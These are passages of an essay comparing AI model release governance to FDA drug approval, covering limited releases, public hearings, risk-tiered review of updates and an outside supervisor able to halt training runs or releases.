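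A limited release is the kind of AI release most like a drug trial, because the developer can choose who takes part, compare the new model with the old one, and return everyone to the old one. The confidential board can monitor all of this, and a public committee could then use the board's closed report as evidence.

The best reason to hold a public hearing is that general release creates risks for people who never chose to use the model, and experts have no special authority to decide which risks those people should accept. The case is stronger if the developer plans to publish the weights, because that can't be undone and a hearing would delay it by only 11 weeks. Someone would still have to weigh the delay against the benefits of earlier access, such as letting programmers fix security flaws sooner.

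Not every update needs review by both bodies. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests sorting changes by risk before testing. The level of risk would determine how widely and for how long the developer tests the change, and who must approve it. A public committee could set the levels and leave the board to apply them, which would let minor updates go ahead while the committee prepared for the most dangerous models.

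An FDA committee is useful partly because the agency it advises can refuse to approve a drug. A US committee on AI would now advise either the developer or an agency that cannot block a release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models. That would give a committee's advice the same legal backing as advice to the FDA.

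Rosenbacke and colleagues want a contract that lets an outside supervisor stop a company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a stated level of ability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. They do not regard the ability to warn, audit or publish as control. The supervisor's powers would take effect only after a set number of developers had joined, so that the first company to sign would not be penalised. The closest medical counterpart to such a supervisor is the FDA when it imposes a clinical hold.
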